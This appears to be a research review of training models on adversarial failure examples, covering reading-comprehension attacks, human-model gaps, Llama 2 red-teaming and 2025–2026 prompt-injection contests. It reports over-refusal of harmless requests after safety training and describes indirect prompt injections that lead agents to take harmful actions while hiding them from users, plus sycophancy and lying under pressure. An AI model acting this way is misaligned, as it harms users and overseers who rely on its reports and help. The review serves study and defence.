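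Some evidence exists for recent language models, though it comes from attacks that a program found. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) studied attacks on models that grade other models' answers and reported that up to 62.6% of the attacks also worked on another open model. The attack success rate was 73.8% against the most vulnerable of seven different models, but 19.3% against a majority vote of all seven. This suggests that the models' weaknesses overlap without being identical, although a vote would also help if the other models were just harder to fool.

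### A changed surface

Jia and Liang also tested whether training could fix the weakness to distracting sentences. To build each distracting sentence, their program took the question and replaced names and numbers with similar ones and some other words with their opposites. It then combined the altered question with a made-up answer of the right type, and crowdworkers corrected the grammar.

In one example, a passage says that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question asks which quarterback was 38 in that game. After a sentence was added saying that quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV, a version of BiDAF changed its answer from "John Elway", which was correct, to "Jeff Dean". Adding such sentences lowered the average score of 16 published models from 75 to 36. People's scores fell from 92.6 to 79.5, mostly because of ordinary mistakes unrelated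 to the added sentence.

The researchers then trained a new BiDAF on the original data plus a copy of each example with a distracting sentence added. They used the program's sentences without correcting them. As a control, they trained another BiDAF on the original data alone. They then changed the attack by moving the distracting sentence from the end of the passage to the beginning and using different made-up answers.

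| Test passages | Original training data | Plus distracting sentences |
|---|---|---|
| No added sentence | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| Sentence at the end, familiar made-up answers | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| Sentence at the start, new made-up answers | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Training closed 87% of the performance gap between the first attack and unaltered passages, but only 12% for the altered attack. Jia and Liang concluded that the model had learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual made-up answers. They changed the sentence's position and the made-up answers at the same time, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

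This result is convincing because both attacks were about equally hard before training, so the altered version wasn't simply more difficult. Without the altered version, researchers would have seen the score double with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, and might well have concluded that they had removed the blind spot.

People vary their wording more than this program did, which makes such a crude shortcut less likely. But human writers have habits too, and the hypothesis-only results for Adversarial NLI suggest that models can exploit them. To run the same test on human attacks, researchers could ask new writers to reword held-out failure examples while keeping what made them difficult, and have other people confirm the answers. They would then compare the model's performance on the reworded and original examples, before and after retraining.

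The emoji attack on hate speech detectors came close to this, because it expressed hate in a form the detectors had rarely seen. But the writers composed new statements instead of rewording old ones, so more than the form changed.

### A few examples of the failure

Liu and colleagues proposed inoculation by fine-tuning to find out why a model fails. They take a model trained on an ordinary dataset and train it further on a small number of examples from a challenge set, which is a test built around one kind of difficulty. They stop when accuracy on ordinary development data has not improved for five passes through the new examples, then test the model on both ordinary and challenge data.

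If accuracy on the challenge set rises to match accuracy on ordinary examples, and accuracy on ordinary examples stays high, the failure probably came from a gap in the training data. A hundred examples are probably too few to teach a network an entirely new ability. They more likely teach it when to use an ability it already had but that its original training data didn't require.

If a model still fails after training on examples of the problem, it becomes more plausible that the cause is a limit of the model rather than missing data. This conclusion is provisional because the model may need more examples. On the numerical reasoning set, for example, one NLI network needed 100 examples to close the gap and another needed 750.

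In a third outcome, accuracy on ordinary examples falls. The new examples then conflict with the old ones, perhaps because one label is more common in one dataset than in the other or because a shortcut works in only one of them. Liu and colleagues ran the test on six challenge sets.

| Challenge | What the test adds | Result after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" after the hypothesis | Closes |
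| Negation | "and false is not true" after the hypothesis | Closes |
| Spelling | A misspelled word in the hypothesis | Stays |
| Length | "and true is true" five times after the passage | Stays |
| Numerical reasoning | Statements about quantities | Closes, with a loss on ordinary data |
| Distracting sentences | Jia and Liang's sentences at the end of the passage | Mostly closes, with a loss on ordinary data |

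One of the NLI networks, ESIM, closed more than 90% of the gap on word overlap and negation after training on 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the size of its original training set. It made little progress on spelling, even when the researchers gave it access to individual letters. The length result means less for ESIM because its accuracy on that set was only 2.5 points lower to begin with.

The word overlap and negation results help explain why, in Adversarial NLI, RoBERTa barely improved on these two stress tests after training on about 163,000 examples from the attack rounds. If the model fails because its training data lacks relevant examples, only adding such examples will help, and people trying to fool a model have little reason to write "and false is not true". The comparison isn't exact, because Nie and colleagues say only that they "tuned" their models on development data from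 each test. They may have used that data only to choose settings, since training RoBERTa on it should have fixed the failures as easily as it did for the older networks.

A model can pass this test without learning what the challenge set was meant to measure, as happened with the numerical reasoning set. Liu and colleagues thought BiDAF had probably found a shortcut too, because the distracting sentences always came last. They also warned against using the method when nearly all the examples have the same label. Every example in the antonym stress test is a contradiction, so a model could score perfectly by always giving that answer.

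Later researchers had similar trouble with stronger models. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) describes a RoBERTa model that judged statements about tables. Fine-tuning it on 100 to 300 altered examples improved its accuracy on similar examples but lowered it on the original tests. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) raises the possibility that fine-tuning teaches a question-answering model the peculiarities of the challenge set, and proposes changes to the method to deal with this.

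We can ask the same question about human attacks using the results of Beat the AI. Bartolo and colleagues trained each model on SQuAD alone and then on SQuAD plus 30,000 questions that had fooled one of the three models. That many examples give each model a better chance to learn than a few would. The table shows scores on held-out questions that had fooled the same type of model.

| Model | SQuAD only | Plus 30,000 adversarial questions | People | Share of the gap to people closed |
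|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 21.3 | 27.0 | 78.5 | 10% |
| BERT | 35.9 | 62.2 | 76.9 | 64% |
| RoBERTa | 26.7 | 52.7 | 73.7 | 55% |

None of the models lost accuracy on SQuAD. After training on the same data, BERT and RoBERTa scored above 70 on the questions that had fooled BiDAF, while BiDAF hardly improved. The data was therefore good enough, but BiDAF couldn't use it. For BERT and RoBERTa, the training filled a large gap in the original data. The remaining failures could reflect limits of the models, too few examples, or answers on which people disagree.

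### Later attackers

Developers want training on current attacks to help against future ones. Researchers can test whether it does by training a model on early attacks and measuring its accuracy on later ones. Adversarial NLI reported discouraging results for training on round 1 and testing on round 2, although the round 2 test was harsh.

Sinha and colleagues trained a text generator, T5, to imitate the round 1 attacks, then trained BERT on the imitations as well. In direct imitation, T5 receives a passage and a label and writes a matching hypothesis. In guided imitation, a small classifier also steers T5 toward the intended label as it writes, and the result often mixes phrases from earlier attacks.

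| BERT's training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data and round 1 | 44.1 | 32.5 | 29.4 |
| Plus word substitutions in round 1 attacks | 24.1 | 27.9 | 30.3 |
| Plus direct imitations of ordinary examples | 22.9 | 28.1 | 29.4 |
| Plus direct imitations of round 1 attacks | 48.2 | 39.1 | 40.2 |
| Plus guided imitations of round 1 attacks | 50.1 | 43.4 | 39.9 |

Training on machine-written imitations of human attacks raised BERT's accuracy on the later rounds by 7 to 11 points. Direct imitations of ordinary examples did not help, and neither did one popular method of swapping words in the attacks, so extra machine-written text alone doesn't explain the gain. The first attackers' work contained something that also helped against later attackers and that BERT had not learned from the original examples.

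It isn't clear what BERT learned from the direct imitations. Sinha and colleagues checked 100 of them by hand and found that only 39% had the right label, compared with 78% of the guided ones. With three possible labels, 39% is only a little better than chance, yet training on this data raised the round 3 score by almost 11 points. So many wrong labels should have done more harm if the model was learning to reason about the passages. Perhaps BERT mostly learned to reverse the patterns that had led it to wrong answers.

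The result is less certain for small numbers of attacks. Sinha and colleagues varied how many round 1 examples the generator learned from, but always had it produce 10,000 imitations. With 100 or 200 examples, BERT scored about 28% on round 2 and 29% on round 3. With 500 it scored 30.8% and 32.6%, and with 1,024 it scored 36.5% and 36.1%. They concluded that about 1,000 human examples improve accuracy on later attacks, but that gains don't carry over reliably with fewer than 500.

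All the scores up to 500 examples are below the 33% expected from guessing, and the scores for 1,024 examples are only about three points above it. The BERT model had also trained on all of the roughly 17,000 examples from round 1, and only the generator was limited to 1,000. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a developer who has collected just 1,000 attacks would see the same benefit.

Gains on hate speech, measured by AUC, were smaller. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen hateful entry higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guided imitations of round 2 attacks raised AUC from 0.78 to 0.80 on round 3 and from 0.77 to 0.79 on round 4, but both gains are within measurement uncertainty. Direct imitations lowered AUC slightly on both rounds.

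The imitations also reduced BERT's accuracy on SNLI and MultiNLI. Nobody attacked the retrained models, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge, so the later rounds contain only attacks that people had written against other models. People who could see the retrained models' answers might have found different weaknesses.

### Selection and disputable labels

All five tests assume that the collected failures are worth explaining. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) gives several reasons to doubt this. A new model can do well on a test built from another model's mistakes by making different errors rather than fewer, because the test omits inputs that fool only the new model. Such a test also omits skills that the other model has already mastered, so it covers less and less of the task.

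Bowman and Dahl raised a separate objection about labels. Some examples are mislabeled because of carelessness or vague instructions, but others have more than one reasonable reading. Most American English speakers would say that "Ed ate a burrito" does not entail "Ed ate a sandwich", though they note that some pedants and regulators have argued that it does. Li and Michael pointed out that a search for failures may collect too many of these ambiguous examples.

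*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* supports both objections with its experiments on filtered tests. Filtering kept too many examples with disputed labels, and the ranking of the 18 models changed depending on which of them the researchers used as the filter. With the strongest filters, the models' scores on the two NLI datasets were so close that a handful of examples could change the order. Small differences between architectures on adversarial tests, like some of those above, therefore deserve little weight.

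However, disputable labels can't explain most of the failures in Adversarial NLI. Other people had confirmed every test example, and the linguist who labelled the development examples found only 3% to 4% in each round ambiguous or debatably labelled. That is one expert's judgement, but RoBERTa still got more than half of the test examples in rounds 2 and 3 wrong after training on all the data. Disagreement may matter more in Beat the AI, where people scored between 74 and 79 on the confirmed test questions.

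The tests also address the objection about selection. Most failures persisted in new copies of the model, so they weren't only accidents of one model. After training on some failures, BERT and RoBERTa closed more than half of the gap to human performance on questions they had not seen, so the labels weren't mostly random mistakes. The failures must have something in common that a model can learn, though this could include habits of the writers as well as real features of the task.

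Bowman and Dahl's criticism is stronger against using failure examples to rank models than against training on them. They suggest that researchers use ordinary tests for routine comparisons and occasionally hold competitions in which people attack several systems, to see which is hardest to fool. Such a competition could also measure how much protection the failure examples had added, if the same writers attacked the original model, a copy retrained with failure examples and a copy retrained without them.

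## The gap between models and people

If training has removed a blind spot, the model should be about as accurate as people on inputs of that kind. The gap between them is therefore a natural measure of how much of the blind spot remains. But the human score depends on who answers, how researchers combine the answers and which examples they discard, and these choices can change the gap by several points.

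Suppose 80 out of 100 people choose the official label on every example in a test. A person picked at random scores 80% on average, but a majority vote of all 100 scores 100%. A model that scores 85% is five points better than the average person and 15 points worse than the vote. The individual score is more useful for deciding whether a model could replace a single reviewer, while the vote is closer to the best people can do together.

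### How researchers measure human accuracy

After dropping the 21 hypotheses that too few crowdworkers had labelled correctly, Wallace and colleagues collected five new labels for each of the others and scored every label separately. Individuals were right 93.2% of the time, compared with 84.4% for the RoBERTa model trained on the updated-model group's data. If people's mistakes were independent, a majority vote of five would be right 99.7% of the time, and the gap would grow from 8.8 points to 15.3. A real vote would gain less, because people tend to make mistakes on the same hypotheses.

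Dropping the disputed hypotheses had a smaller effect. At most nine of 15 workers had labelled each of them correctly, so people would have scored no more than 60% on them. Keeping them would have lowered the human score to between 91.2% and 92.5%. The new labels also made the comparison fairer. If researchers filter and score with the same labels, some examples stay in the test only because the people who labelled them happened to get them right.

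The human scores in Beat the AI are inflated because the same answers were used to filter the test questions and to compute the scores. Bartolo and colleagues dropped the questions on which none of three checkers matched the writer's answer, then picked one of the three checkers' answers at random for the human score. Every remaining question had at least one match, so people would match about a third of the time even if all the matches were luck.

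The filter removed about 12% of the questions that had fooled BiDAF, 15% of those that had fooled BERT and 17% of those that had fooled RoBERTa. People matched the writer's exact words on 62.6%, 63.9% and 58.7% of the remaining questions. If we count every removed question as a human error, these figures fall to about 55%, 55% and 49%. Those estimates are too low because some of the removed questions had wrong answers, but the published scores are probably too high. Models would also have lost points on the removed questions, so the filter's effect on the gap between models and people is harder to determine.

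Nie and colleagues published no human score on the Adversarial NLI test. The closest figure is how often the checkers' labels matched the writer's, which was 86.1% in round 1, 84.6% in round 2 and 83.9% in round 3. These percentages appear to cover only confirmed examples. In round 1, checkers rejected about 38% of the apparent failures, and at most one of three checkers can have agreed with the writer on a rejected example. If the rejected examples were included, agreement in that round couldn't have exceeded about 75%.

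An example counted as confirmed only if at least two of every three checkers agreed with the writer, so the checkers' majority vote on these examples was always right. New people labelling the same examples would therefore probably score lower than the agreement figures. A sound human baseline would need labels from new people, as in the ten-passage study.

The same measure gives 85.8% for SNLI and 85.2% for MultiNLI, compared with RoBERTa's scores of 92.6% and 91.0%. The comparison is loose because a dataset's official label can differ from the writer's. But it suggests that by 2019 a model could predict the official labels of ordinary examples better than an individual checker could, while crowdworkers could still fool it within a few tries.

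The choice of official label also matters. Madaan and colleagues took more than 1,500 examples from each of two ordinary datasets, MultiNLI and SNLI, and replaced the official label with the one that most of 100 people had chosen. This changed 32% of the MultiNLI labels and 25% of the SNLI labels. On the MultiNLI examples, the same models' average accuracy rose by more than five points, and some models gained more than ten. In one supposed error, 31 of the 100 people agreed with the model.

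### The published gaps

The table collects the early results. The figures for the ten passages are accuracies, the figures for question answering are F1 scores, and the human figures for Adversarial NLI are the checkers' agreement rates. All the models had trained on failure examples from the same project.

| Test | People | Best model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten passages | 93.2 | 85.8 (ALBERT) | 7.4 |
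| Questions that fooled BiDAF | 78.5 | 74.1 (RoBERTa) | 4.4 |
| Questions that fooled BERT | 76.9 | 65.1 (RoBERTa) | 11.8 |
| Questions that fooled RoBERTa | 73.7 | 54.2 (BERT) | 19.5 |
| Adversarial NLI, round 1 | 86.1 | 73.8 (RoBERTa) | 12.3 |
| Adversarial NLI, round 2 | 84.6 | 50.7 (XLNet) | 33.9 |
| Adversarial NLI, round 3 | 83.9 | 48.3 (XLNet) | 35.6 |

The gap between people and models in question answering grew as writers faced stronger models. From the first set of questions to the third, people's score fell by 4.8 points, while the best model's fell by 19.9. Ambiguous or difficult questions therefore can't explain most of the wider gap. The third test used questions selected because RoBERTa failed them, which accounts for some of the growth.

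Scoring by exact match instead of F1 shrinks the three gaps to 2.8, 8.8 and 15.7 points but doesn't change their pattern. Two people often choose overlapping answers with slightly different boundaries, which lowers their scores more under exact match than under F1.

On the ten passages, people made about seven errors per 100 hypotheses and ALBERT about 14. Training on the updated-model group's hypotheses had closed 69% of ALBERT's original gap to people, compared with 58% for ordinary hypotheses.

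### Failure examples and better models

The gap between a model and people can narrow because the model trains on failures or because researchers switch to a better model. The table shows how much of the original model's F1 gap to people each change closed in experiments by Bartolo and colleagues. The "original model" is a copy of the one that writers attacked, retrained on ordinary data. Training on failures used all 30,000 failure examples from the project.

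| Change | Questions that fooled BiDAF | Questions that fooled BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Train the original model on the failure examples | 10% | 64% |
| Switch to RoBERTa, with ordinary data only | 75% | 19% |
| Switch to RoBERTa and train it on the failure examples | 92% | 71% |

Switching to RoBERTa helped far more than training on the failure examples did for questions that BiDAF had got wrong, but far less for questions that BERT had got wrong. Even the 19% is inflated, because the test consists of BERT's mistakes.

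RoBERTa improved on BiDAF much more than it improved on BERT. A large advance in models can make old failures mostly irrelevant, but between models of similar ability, most of the improvement comes from the failure examples. The two gains are partly additive, since using a better model and training on failure examples together narrowed the gap with people the most on both sets.

The progress on Adversarial NLI that Madaan and colleagues measured in 2024 also seems to come from better models, since nobody had fine-tuned those models on the failure examples. The models scored at most 70%, still about 14 points below the checkers' agreement rate on round 3. But language models have improved a great deal since then, so we can't tell from that gap whether people still have an advantage on this test.

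### Scoring questions by the human advantage

A low success rate doesn't show why a question is hard. "What is a capital of Georgia?" could mean the country or the US state, so a correct answer may be marked wrong. "Who founded Tbilisi?" is clear, but many people don't know the answer. People might have the same success rate on both questions.

Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, proposed a measure called AdvScore to separate such cases. It gives a question a high score if skilled people are more likely than skilled models to answer it correctly, and lowers the score if the question gives inconsistent results among the best people. The calculation uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. The probability that person or model i answers question j correctly is

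P = σ(γⱼ(βᵢ − θⱼ)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here β is skill and θ is the question's difficulty. When they are equal, the probability of success is 50%. γ measures how strongly success depends on skill. For an ambiguous question, γ should be close to zero, because skilled people do little better than anyone else.

The researchers fit these values to the answers of many people and models. They take the people with above-average skill, average their skill, and calculate how likely someone at that level is to answer the question. They do the same for models. The difference between the two probabilities is the margin, μ, and the final score is

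AdvScore = μ(1 + κ) / (1 + δ)

The discount δ measures how much the probability of success varies among the most skilled people. The bonus κ raises the score of questions that separate skilled from unskilled subjects. For positive γ, κ equals 1 − e^(−γ), so it lies between zero and one. A dataset's AdvScore is the average over its questions, and a negative score means skilled models have the advantage.

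Sung and colleagues compared four datasets using ten models, ranging from a 2020 retrieval system to GPT-4 and Llama 3. For their own dataset, AdvQA, five expert trivia writers wrote 399 questions while watching several small models try to answer them. After editing and complaints from players, 182 remained. Eight teams of trivia experts and 165 crowdworkers supplied the human answers.

| Dataset | Kind of question | Margin | AdvScore |
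|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | Trivia written to fool models | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | Trivia written to fool models | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | Claims to judge true or false | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | Questions that combine two facts | −0.12 | −0.21 |

On AdvQA, skilled people were 17 percentage points more likely than skilled models to be right. Asked for the president of the country that the second letter of BRICS stands for, people answered "Putin", but GPT-4 answered "Russia", stopping one step too early. On Bamboogle, skilled models were more likely to be right. Asked who directed the highest-grossing film, one person replied "No idea", while GPT-4 named James Cameron.

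The human advantage shrank as the researchers added newer models to the calculation, but this is not evidence that training on failure examples closed the gap. TrickMe had the highest score in 2020 and then fell sharply. FM2 and Bamboogle have had negative scores since 2022, and AdvQA fell the least. The 2020 scores depend on the retrieval system alone, so the early part of the decline mostly reflects how much better GPT-3 and its successors were than that system. Sung and colleagues thought that models had either become better at checking facts or trained on questions similar to those in FM2, but they couldn't tell which.

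AdvQA also had the advantages of being the newest dataset and of excluding questions that its human players considered unfair. Removing those questions left better ones, but it probably raised the human score too. The choice of people also matters, since a trivia expert and a crowdworker could differ from each other by more than either differs from a model.

AdvScore's formula is also limited because it places people and models on a single scale of skill. Whenever γ is positive, the more skilled side is more likely to answer correctly, so the margin has the same sign for every such question. Consistent with this, all 182 AdvQA questions received positive scores.

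About 45% of people and 17% of models correctly answered a Bamboogle question about when the university where plutonium was discovered was founded, yet the question's AdvScore was −0.365. Sung and colleagues cite such cases as evidence that raw success rates can mislead. They are partly right, because the models' average includes weak systems. But people may also be better at some kinds of question and worse at others, which a single scale can't represent. A blind spot is this sort of uneven ability, so AdvScore is more useful for deciding whether a whole dataset still favours people than for finding the particular questions on which they do better.

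### Images

In vision, too, gaps between models and people that seem nearly closed on ordinary tests can reappear when people try to make the models fail. By 2021, models that answer questions about pictures were approaching human accuracy on the most widely used test. For *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021) asked people to find a question about each picture that a leading model would get wrong. A wide range of other leading models also did poorly on these questions.

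A more recent experiment, in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), compared people with models before and after repair, although a program, not people, produced the attacks. These covered photographs with partly transparent geometric patterns. Six people sorted 25 photographs at each of four levels of transparency into ten categories, with no time limit. Their average accuracy stayed above 93% at every level.

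The researchers gave five models the same ten choices. Four had not trained on the patterns, and their performance often dropped sharply even at the faintest level. The fifth was a ResNet50, an older image classifier, which the researchers had fine-tuned on a dataset with patterns over half of the images. It did much better, even though the test used a differently shaped pattern.

In further tests, fine-tuned ResNet50 models handled new shapes but not new colours. The training therefore helped with more than the exact patterns it contained, but it did not give the models people's general ability to see past a pattern.

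More ordinary data helped only slowly. Across 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, the success rate of attacks fell by about 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in data, or about 13 points over the whole range. It fell by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in model size, but larger models also tended to have more training data, so the two effects overlap.

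## Language models retrained after human red-teaming

A classifier chooses from a few labels, so people can check its answer against one correct label. A general language model writes free text, and people can disagree about whether its reply to, for example, a medical question is harmful, too cautious or fine. The number of failures counted therefore depends partly on the rules used to judge the replies.

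When a retrained model resists more attacks, we also usually can't tell how much of the gain came from human failure examples, because developers train on human attacks alongside sample answers, people's preferences between answers, and attacks written by machines. Human and machine attacks overlap too. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming contests, used an automated attacker that had learned partly from people's attacks in those contests.

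### Two measures from Llama 2

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, is an early account of repeated human attacks on a general language model. More than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law, attacked successive versions over several months. Meta used data from each exercise to train later versions.

Meta measured the share of earlier failures that a new version no longer produced, which averaged 90%. It also measured how many prompts one person could find per hour that drew a harmful reply. For the model with 7 billion parameters, this number fell from 1.8 to 0.45.

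The hourly rate is a more direct test of whether training removes blind spots. Meta could train on the old prompts, so a model that had learned to refuse only those wordings would still score well on the first measure, but not in a fresh attack. The hourly rate fell by three quarters, whereas it would have stayed level if retraining had only replaced old failures with others that were equally easy to find.

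Like the search times for Redwood's injury classifier, this rate reflects how much effort it takes to find a failure rather than how many failures remain. Meta's report doesn't describe a simultaneous attack on an unchanged version of the model, so differences between the attackers could explain part of the fall. The versions also differed in ways other than their red-teaming data.

Another of Meta's comparisons better isolates the effect of training on adversarial prompts. The researchers compared two intermediate versions of the model, one trained with these prompts during reinforcement learning and one without. The version trained with them gave fewer very unsafe replies on a fixed test and was about as helpful as the other. But the scores came from reward models, which predict people's ratings, and reinforcement learning trains a model to score well on such predictions. The comparison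 also involved no new attackers.

For its final safety test, Meta had three people rate each reply to about 2,000 adversarial prompts on a five-point scale. A reply counted as a violation if most of them gave it one of the two lowest ratings. Agreement between raters, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.70 to 0.95 across batches and was lower when a model gave many harmful replies.

Other people's tests of Llama 2 also found a difference between known and new failures. At a two-hour event described by the Royal Society, the model generally resisted known disinformation about COVID-19 and climate change. But most of the more than 260 replies that participants submitted contained apparent misinformation. Participants may have submitted mainly their successes, so these numbers can't be read as a failure rate. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a new automated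 search found 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from a version of Llama 2 with an official toxicity rate of 0%.

### Harmless requests that the model refuses

A model can avoid harmful replies by refusing more requests, including harmless ones that it used to answer properly. Such refusals are new failures, and attackers looking for harmful replies won't report them.

Meta trained six versions of Llama 2 with different amounts of safety data, from none to about 100,000 examples, and the same roughly 900,000 examples of helpful behaviour. People produced the safety data by writing prompts they thought would draw unsafe replies, then choosing the safest of several answers. The prompts didn't have to draw unsafe replies, so many were probably not failure examples, but the experiment comes close to testing the effect of training on different amounts of human attacks.

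More safety data made the replies safer and left the average helpfulness score about the same, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests. With all the safety data, the model wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary requests. The rate was much higher on 210 prompts that sounded dangerous but weren't, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. Since only the amount of safety data changed, this is good evidence that the training caused the refusals.

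The blog post *Llama We Doing This Again?* called the 0.05% figure clearly false. The figure depends on which requests Meta tested and how an automatic classifier identified refusals, so users could have seen a very different rate. Meta acknowledged that its safety training sometimes went too far. This probably happened for the same reason that Dinan and colleagues' detector raised false alarms, since nearly every alarming-looking prompt in the safety data called for caution.

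### Public contests since 2025

More recent contests have tested models that can use tools, such as email or a code editor, on a user's behalf. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a message or web page that the model reads while it works. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest that tested 22 models against both these attacks and direct requests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest with 13 models and a $40,000 prize fund. The UK and US government AI institutes and several developers collaborated on it.

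In the 2026 contest, an attack succeeded if the model carried out a specified harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign that it had done so. A program usually checked the action, and a language model usually judged the reply. The table also includes a smaller study, *Render Before Reading* (2026), in which seven paid experts spent 144 hours attacking several models.

| | 2025 contest | 2026 contest | Expert study |
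|---|---|---|---|
| People | Almost 2,000 | 464 | 7 |
| Attempts | About 1,800,000 | 271,588 | 2,894 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 | 386 |
| Successes per 100 attempts | 3.4 | 3.2 | 13.3 |

The rates are not comparable because the tasks and rules differed. In the expert study, for example, an attempt counted as a success if it worked on any of the models, with or without the defence under test. That defence changed how a model received its input, so the study isn't evidence about retraining. It does show the cost of human attacks, which was about $20,000 for the experts' work, or roughly $50 per success.

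In the 2026 contest, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. People found at least one successful attack against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. They had far more information than attackers usually have in practice, including the preceding conversation and the exact action they needed to cause.

Attack success rates depended more on the developer than on general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on a test of difficult science questions, but attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded only 4.8% of the time. Across all the models, the correlation between science scores and attack success was weak and not statistically significant. General ability seems to give less protection against these attacks than it does on reading tasks, where a better model may avoid many of an older model's mistakes,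 as RoBERTa did with BiDAF's.

For every model, successful attacks grew roughly in line with attempts. The attackers showed no sign of running out of failures, but they may not have kept finding new kinds. The researchers removed only exact duplicates, and people could reuse a successful attack with small changes. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Retraining on a few of those might prevent many successes, but the contest didn't test this.

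### Old attacks on newer models

Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the contest models and two others. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Part of this gap arises because some attacks were in the set only because they had fooled Gemini 2.5 Pro.

We can put a limit on that effect. The researchers took at most nine attacks per model for each of 41 scenarios, so no more than 369 came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all 369 worked on it again and none worked on Gemini 3 Pro, excluding them would leave success rates of about 36% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19% for Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model therefore does resist more of the known attacks, though it differs from the older one in much more than any training on attacks. Nobody in the contest developed new attacks against Gemini 3 Pro, so this result is comparable to Llama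 2's 90% rather than to its hourly rate.

The reruns also show that counting repaired failures can overstate the effect of retraining, because some attacks failed when the researchers tried them again on the same model they had originally fooled. Claude and GPT models failed again at least half the time, but many old failures could still disappear without retraining. Some of Llama 2's 90% may be due to this chance variation. A fair test would rerun each old prompt several times on both the old and the new version.

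The 44 attacks that still fooled Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, also worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that fooled Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Developers who collect attacks on a weak model may therefore learn little about what still fools a strong one.

### Training against machine attackers

Some red-teaming is now automated. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trains by having it compete against the models it is meant to improve. Its attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models. Using the same attacker on different versions avoids the changes in human teams that complicate Llama 2's hourly rate. But training against GPT-Red prepares a model for that attacker in particular, and people might try different attacks.

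The researchers also compared GPT-Red with people by removing the human attacks from a set of tasks from the 2026 contest and having GPT-Red write new ones. GPT-Red had a higher average success rate than the human attackers, but the researchers warn that this doesn't mean it is better than people in general.

*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), another experiment with machine attackers, examined where the remaining failures are. The researchers repeatedly updated one defending model and left another unchanged. They compared new attacks that most resembled an earlier success with those that most resembled an earlier failure. If retraining had closed the weak spots found by earlier attacks, resembling an old success should have helped new attacks less than before.

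Against both models, attacks that resembled an earlier successful one worked about 13 percentage points more often than other attacks. In the first half of the experiment, this advantage was 14.1 points just after an update and 12.7 points between updates, a difference well within the margin of error. Later results ruled out a drop in the advantage of more than about three points after an update. Attacks may have become less successful overall, but the models' weakest areas stayed much the same, which suggests incomplete repair more than a shift to new areas. People might have changed tactics more than these attackers did.

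### Automated researchers and ten known failures

AI agents can also design the fix. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced three kinds of failure with little human help. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, tried a similar idea on ten kinds of failure. Its original title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, made a broader claim.

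The failures included agreeing with a user's false belief, lying under pressure, making unsupported claims, revealing private information, and obeying disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks). For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, and used the test results to plan its next attempt.

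The agents could not train on the test questions or on a stronger model's answers. About three quarters of their methods used text that the target model had written, so the study doesn't test training on human-written failures. It does test whether repairing a known failure also fixes cases the agents haven't seen.

The score for each test was the share of the gap to a perfect result that training closed. The researchers combined three to five tests by taking the geometric mean of their scores, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve just one of them.

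For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%.

The comparison favours the agents because they could learn from about 150 scored attempts per failure, whereas the people never saw a result and could not revise their ideas. The best of 150 noisy scores is also likely to overstate how well that attempt worked. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct contest. In separate runs, giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

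### Tests on unseen cases

For each failure, the researchers kept one test hidden from the agents. It covered the same type of failure in another setting, such as a new set of text-based games or a different privacy law. The agents' top method improved results on the hidden test for all ten failures. Selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

The researchers then used Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model invents new situations and talks to the target model to try to draw out the failure. A judge model scores the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. The repaired models did better than the originals for almost every failure and conversation length. This test is the closest the study comes to a fresh attack, but Claude models served as researcher, auditor and judge, and they may overlook the same things.

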